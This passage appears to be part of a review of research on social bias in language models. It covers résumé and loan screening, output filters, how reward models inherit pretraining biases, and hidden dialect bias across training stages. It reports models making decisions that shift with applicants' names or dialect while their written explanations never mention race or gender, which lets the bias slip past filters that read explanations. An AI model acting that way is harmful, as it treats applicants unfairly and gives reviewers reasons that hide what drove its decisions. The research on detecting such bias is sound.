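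The direction of the bias also varies. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on anonymised résumés for jobs in Singapore. Versions of the same résumé differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed. The models could infer ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details, and they tended to rank Chinese men highest and Malay and Indian women lowest. Some hobbies, such as a robotics club, might be relevant to a job, but when only the languages differed, the version with Chinese languages still won most often in all four models tested. The other details may matter too. *Beyond the Name* (2026) points out that the experiment always removed languages last, so it never tested what the other details reveal on their own.

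Removing names is therefore an incomplete solution for prompted models, as it was for the occupation classifiers. Asking models for reasons doesn't reliably help either. In the Singapore tests, the average disparity between groups rose slightly when models had to explain their answers, although some models improved. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that requests for reasons and a statement about diversity and fairness had similarly inconsistent effects on models from 2023 and 2024. Asking for reasons also made those models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Most of them rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men but recommended lower pay for the women, so an audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed the pay bias against women.

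### What an output filter can see

A company might put a filter after the model to check each decision and its explanation. Such a filter can catch an insult, an invalid answer or an explanation that openly relies on race, but not a biased decision whose explanation would be acceptable for some other applicant.

Karvonen and Marks gave Claude 4 Sonnet the same résumé under two names. It accepted Tamika Williams, reasoning that a long career in military computing had given her transferable skills. It rejected Todd Baker because the experience was mostly military and the résumé did not mention modern technology. A recruiter could defend either judgement, so the bias is visible only when the two are compared. Claude's decision changed with the name or pronouns on 63 résumés, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender for any of them. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o also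 found no such mentions in the explanations of other models whose decisions were biased.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of comparison. One language model proposes features that might matter, another rewrites each application with and without the feature, and a statistical test checks whether decisions change more often in one direction. The method then discards features that the tested model usually cites as a reason. In hiring, the remaining effects were about 3 to 5 points. All favoured women or Black candidates, apart from one model's preference for Spanish speakers. On loans, adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 points. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the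 other.

Searching explanations for demographic words could penalise the wrong model. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but Grok sometimes mentioned such features only to call them irrelevant. Such a search would flag Grok far more often, although how often a model mentions a feature does not show whether the feature influenced its responses.

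A filter that keeps records can compare acceptance rates across groups, but it needs many applicants. If the true rates are 40% and 50%, a standard test needs about 380 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they are 40% and 43%, it needs about 4,200 in each group. Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so neither a gap in the recorded rates nor equal rates can establish whether the filter is biased.

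Running each application twice with the name changed avoids that problem, and a company could do it before every decision. If the answers differ, a person can review the case. This would catch the bias in the example above, but it would miss a bias triggered by a college or a hobby unless the company varied those too.

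## Instruction tuning and reward models

A chatbot has usually gone through several rounds of training before anyone writes a prompt for it. Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts the next word of ordinary text and may continue a question instead of answering it. Developers then turn the base model into a chatbot, typically in two stages:

1. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate example answers to questions and requests.
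2. Preference training starts from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each answer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

Developers rarely build the reward model from scratch. They take an existing language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score r, and minimise

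−log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer))

over all the pairs, where σ again converts a number into a probability.

A bias from pretraining can therefore reach the chatbot by two routes: its own starting weights and those of the reward model. Preference training normally penalises the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier version. The exact solution to this problem is

new odds of answer 1 over answer 2 = old odds × exp(β · (r₁ − r₂)),

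where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a chatbot makes the surgeons in its stories men four times as often as women, and β is 1. A reward model that scores both kinds of story equally leaves the odds at 4 to 1. Balance would require stories about women to score 1.39 points higher (log 4). If stories about men score half a point higher instead, the odds rise to about 6.6 to 1.

### Swapping the instruction data

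Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped instruction data between two models to separate the influence of the data from that of the pretrained model. OLMo-7B is normally paired with Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5-11B with Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained each model separately on each dataset, a design they call cross-tuning. They ran every combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, for a total of 12 models.

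They tested each model for 32 cognitive biases by comparing its answers to two versions of a question. For anchoring, one version asks a manager what share of some equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%, then asks the same question. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the irrelevant number raises the answer.

Most of these biases are errors of judgement, such as anchoring or loss aversion, rather than disparities between groups of people. The list includes stereotyping, but its average score in all four combinations was between −0.06 and 0.02, which is within the range the researchers treat as zero. The study therefore provides evidence about how training stages interact, but almost no direct evidence about bias against groups.

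Each model's 32 scores form a bias vector. If instruction data caused the biases, models trained on the same data should have similar vectors. The researchers grouped the vectors in different ways and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. For each model, let a be the average distance to the others in its group and b the average distance to the other group. The model's silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, so 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means the grouping is uninformative. They repeated the analysis with vectors of 6,000 scores, one for each test scenario.

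| How the models were grouped | Silhouette, 32 scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scores |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By an algorithm (k-means) that saw only the vectors | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The pretrained model explained the pattern better than the instruction data did, and two other measures of cluster quality agreed, but even 0.104 is a low score. With the shorter vectors, models built on different pretrained models were about 12% further apart than models built on the same one, compared with about 4% for instruction data. Results also varied considerably with the random seed. OLMo trained on Tulu-2 had status-quo bias scores of −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 with the three seeds.

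Comparing pretrained models also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining data, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture. Itzhak and colleagues trained only a set of added weights (LoRA), which might have preserved more of the original model than full fine-tuning would. They partly addressed this second concern with six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned. The silhouette score was 0.096 when they grouped these versions by pretrained model and 0.014 when they grouped them by instruction data.

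The result seems to conflict with the RoBERTa experiments, in which task data largely determined the occupational bias. The results probably differ because the task data linked gender to every label the classifier had to learn, whereas general instruction data are rarely relevant to anchoring.

### What a reward model inherits

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Earlier work had used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

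The researchers extended this to 54 prompts and to word lists from psychology. Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about communion, such as "friends", lower. The order reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

To find the source, they gave the same prompts to the instruction-tuned and base versions of small Llama and Gemma language models. The probabilities that both versions assigned to the words showed the same split, so it was present before any preference training.

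The researchers also rearranged the formula for preference training. If training on a reward turns one model into another, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities for an answer equals that reward, up to a constant and a scale. The same calculation works for any two models, even if no reward model was used to turn one into the other. The researchers weighted the ratios so that very improbable words did not dominate, then compared 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models. The implied reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in every pair, and the difference tended to grow with model size.

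Finally, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stabilised without closing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even with that much data, a third model, Qwen, still differed from both. Two existing reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method deliberately preserves part of the original language model.

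Although preferring "love" to "freedom" is not itself a bias against anyone, it could become one, since research has found that recommendation letters describe women as more communal and less agentic than men. The study that found the preference for "love" did not test letters or applicants.

Research on dialect provides direct evidence of a group disparity in reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared paired texts in African American English (AAE) and mainstream white English. Reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on the AAE texts, and often gave those texts lower scores. The disparity could come from the pretrained models or from the preference data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that AAE makes up as little as 0.007% of the documents in some major training datasets.

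### Open and hidden bias

Preference training clearly makes chatbots less likely to insult people. Whether it removes the underlying associations is a separate question, and the best-known evidence that it does not is now historical. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, later published in Nature, gave language models the same content in AAE and in Standard American English. They then compared the probabilities of adjectives describing the speaker:

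log P(adjective | AAE text) − log P(adjective | standard text).

A positive value for "lazy" means that the dialect alone made the word more likely. The models ranged from GPT-2 and RoBERTa to GPT-4, according to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*. Gupta's *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* reports that the models produced words such as "brilliant" and "ambitious" when asked about Black people, but "suspicious" and "ignorant" for writers of AAE whose race the prompt did not state. Training with human feedback improved the models' open statements about Black people but left the dialect associations in place, which widened the gap between the two.

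One would expect this if preference data mostly concern answers that mention race. Similarly, training on pictures without yellow squares often did not remove the response to the square.

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the question beyond dialect by adapting psychologists' tests of implicit bias. Models that appeared unbiased when asked directly still showed stereotyped associations in indirect tests. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) refined these tests and ran them on Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet", while implicit prompts asked it to pair the words itself.

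| Test | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with linking black to negative words | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: pairs black with the negative words | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment seems to have reduced open bias and increased hidden bias, but the hidden bias result may reflect associations with "black" and "white" as colours rather than as races. When the prompts made clear that the words meant colours, the aligned model's result was almost the same, at 93.6%. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the result fell to 38.5%, so the model paired the negative words with the white-associated names more often than with the Black-associated ones.

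The researchers argue that alignment makes the model less likely to read the ambiguous words as race, so whatever it has learned about avoiding racism does not take effect. An experiment on the smaller Llama 3 8B supports the first part of this argument. They copied the model's internal activations for "black" and "white" into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model pushed the answer towards colour, while those from the base model had almost no effect either way. The 91.4% figure is less convincing as a measure of racial bias, because many texts associate black with menace and white with innocence without referring to people, and the result for names points the other way.

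### Hidden bias in 2026

Newer studies complicate the idea that language models show bias covertly but not overtly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a mini version of GPT-4 rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in African American English (AAE) and the other in standard English. All three models rated the AAE tweets lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones. The gap for "articulate" was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, and the gap for "determined" was below 0.2. In DeepSeek-V3, the gaps grew by an average of 52% when the prompt included both tweets.

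Stating the dialect increased the gaps in side-by-side ratings by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann's findings, but naming a dialect is a different test from naming a race. Ratings of how articulate or sophisticated a tweet is may also partly reflect how formal it is, so large gaps on those traits are weaker evidence of prejudice than a gap on laziness would be.

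The remaining effect on adjective probabilities appears small. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open models on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. AAE made negative adjectives about 17% more probable on average, only modestly more than a trivial change did, such as whether the person liked red or blue. AAE also made some pairs of opposites more likely, such as "dirty" and "clean" for a roommate, which no coherent stereotype would do. Still, all ten models associated AAE with more negative adjectives in the roommate test. The averages mix base and instruction-tuned models, so they don't isolate the effect of later training.

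Explicit descriptions of people can even produce the reverse of the expected bias. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models and about 500 people per task short descriptions of imagined people, varying several characteristics at once. Social scientists use this method because it makes people less likely to hide their prejudices, but it did not work that way on the models. Models rated men up to 0.26 points lower than women on a seven-point scale of how close a relationship they could imagine with the person described, while the human ratings showed no significant difference. Instruction-tuned models in particular favoured marginalised groups, yet biases against the same groups remained in less explicit tests. The résumé tests described earlier, in which instruction-tuned models favoured women and Black candidates but not disabled ones,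 are consistent with these results.

### Following one model through its training

Few developers publish the intermediate versions of a chatbot. The Allen Institute for AI does so for OLMo 3, so researchers have used it to study when biases appear. Its later training has three stages: instruction tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. DPO trains the model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

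In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive versions of a model write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not specify gender. Relative to the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times in the final version. If the base model writes about women 20% of the time in an occupation, multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises the share to 44%. If the starting share is 1%, it rises only to about 3%.

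Later training raised the share of women but left the ranking of occupations much as it was. The odds that a character was a woman were still more than a thousand times higher for secretaries than for carpenters. The change did not bring the stories closer to reality, because the base model already overrepresented women relative to the US workforce in nearly all the occupations considered. Simple counts in the instruction data do not explain the shift, since words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men.

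When the prompt did state the worker's gender, later training created a new disparity. In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied in content than stories about men. With later training, stories about men became much more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women became more varied by 0.27 standard deviations after instruction tuning and showed no significant gain after the stages that followed.

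Other biases entered or grew at different points:

- Age bias in hiring worsened significantly during instruction tuning and hardly changed afterwards, according to *Monocultural Biases* (2026). The influence of candidates' qualifications also increased most at that stage.
- A preference for harmless options appeared at the DPO stage in one version of the model, as *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found. It did not appear in a sister model whose DPO data compared reasoning instead of an assistant's conduct.
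- The neurons that *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) linked to social bias were spread across the layers in nearly the same way throughout eight later checkpoints. This suggests that pretraining determines where the model encodes bias, though not how strongly those neurons affect its answers.

Vo, Dang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results with their 2026 paper, *Deep and shallow biases in language models*. They studied arbitrary preferences, such as always naming the monarch when asked for a random butterfly, rather than group bias. They called a preference deep if it survived when they put the same question in 30 everyday scenarios, and shallow if it did not. From the base version of OLMo 3 to the final one, deep preferences rose only from 9.8% to 12.6% of the 4,442 questions, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Most preferences were also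 shallow in two commercial models from 2026, Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

If group biases behave in the same way, a test with one fixed wording will mostly detect what later training added. Vo and colleagues also report that further fine-tuning reduced deep preferences by 4.5 percentage points, from 10.8% in the instruction-tuned model, and shallow ones by 10.3 points, from 25.0%. Both kinds fell by about two-fifths, although Vo and colleagues conclude from the difference in percentage points that deep preferences are harder to remove.

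### Late training that targets hidden bias

Later training can reduce hidden bias when developers aim it at the right behaviour. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama 3 8B on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" could have meant colours but the answer treated them as race. In the implicit test, the share of pairings that linked black to negative words fell from 97.3% to about 42%, near the unbiased 50%. The training made race more prominent, which is the opposite of erasing it from a representation.

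The model also improved on tests outside the training examples. Changing only the earlier layers reduced agreement with explicitly biased statements from 61.1% to 11.5%, and biased answers on a standard set of questions about race from 46.5% to 26.4%. Changing every layer reduced agreement with the explicitly biased statements further, to 0.5%, but the model then failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% when only the earlier layers changed.

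Dialect bias has been harder to correct. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each African American English tweet the ratings it had originally given the standard English version. This narrowed the gap for about half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately. When the model compared tweets side by side, the gap grew for eight traits and shrank for four. The target ratings had all come from tweets rated separately, which may be why the correction carried over poorly to comparisons.
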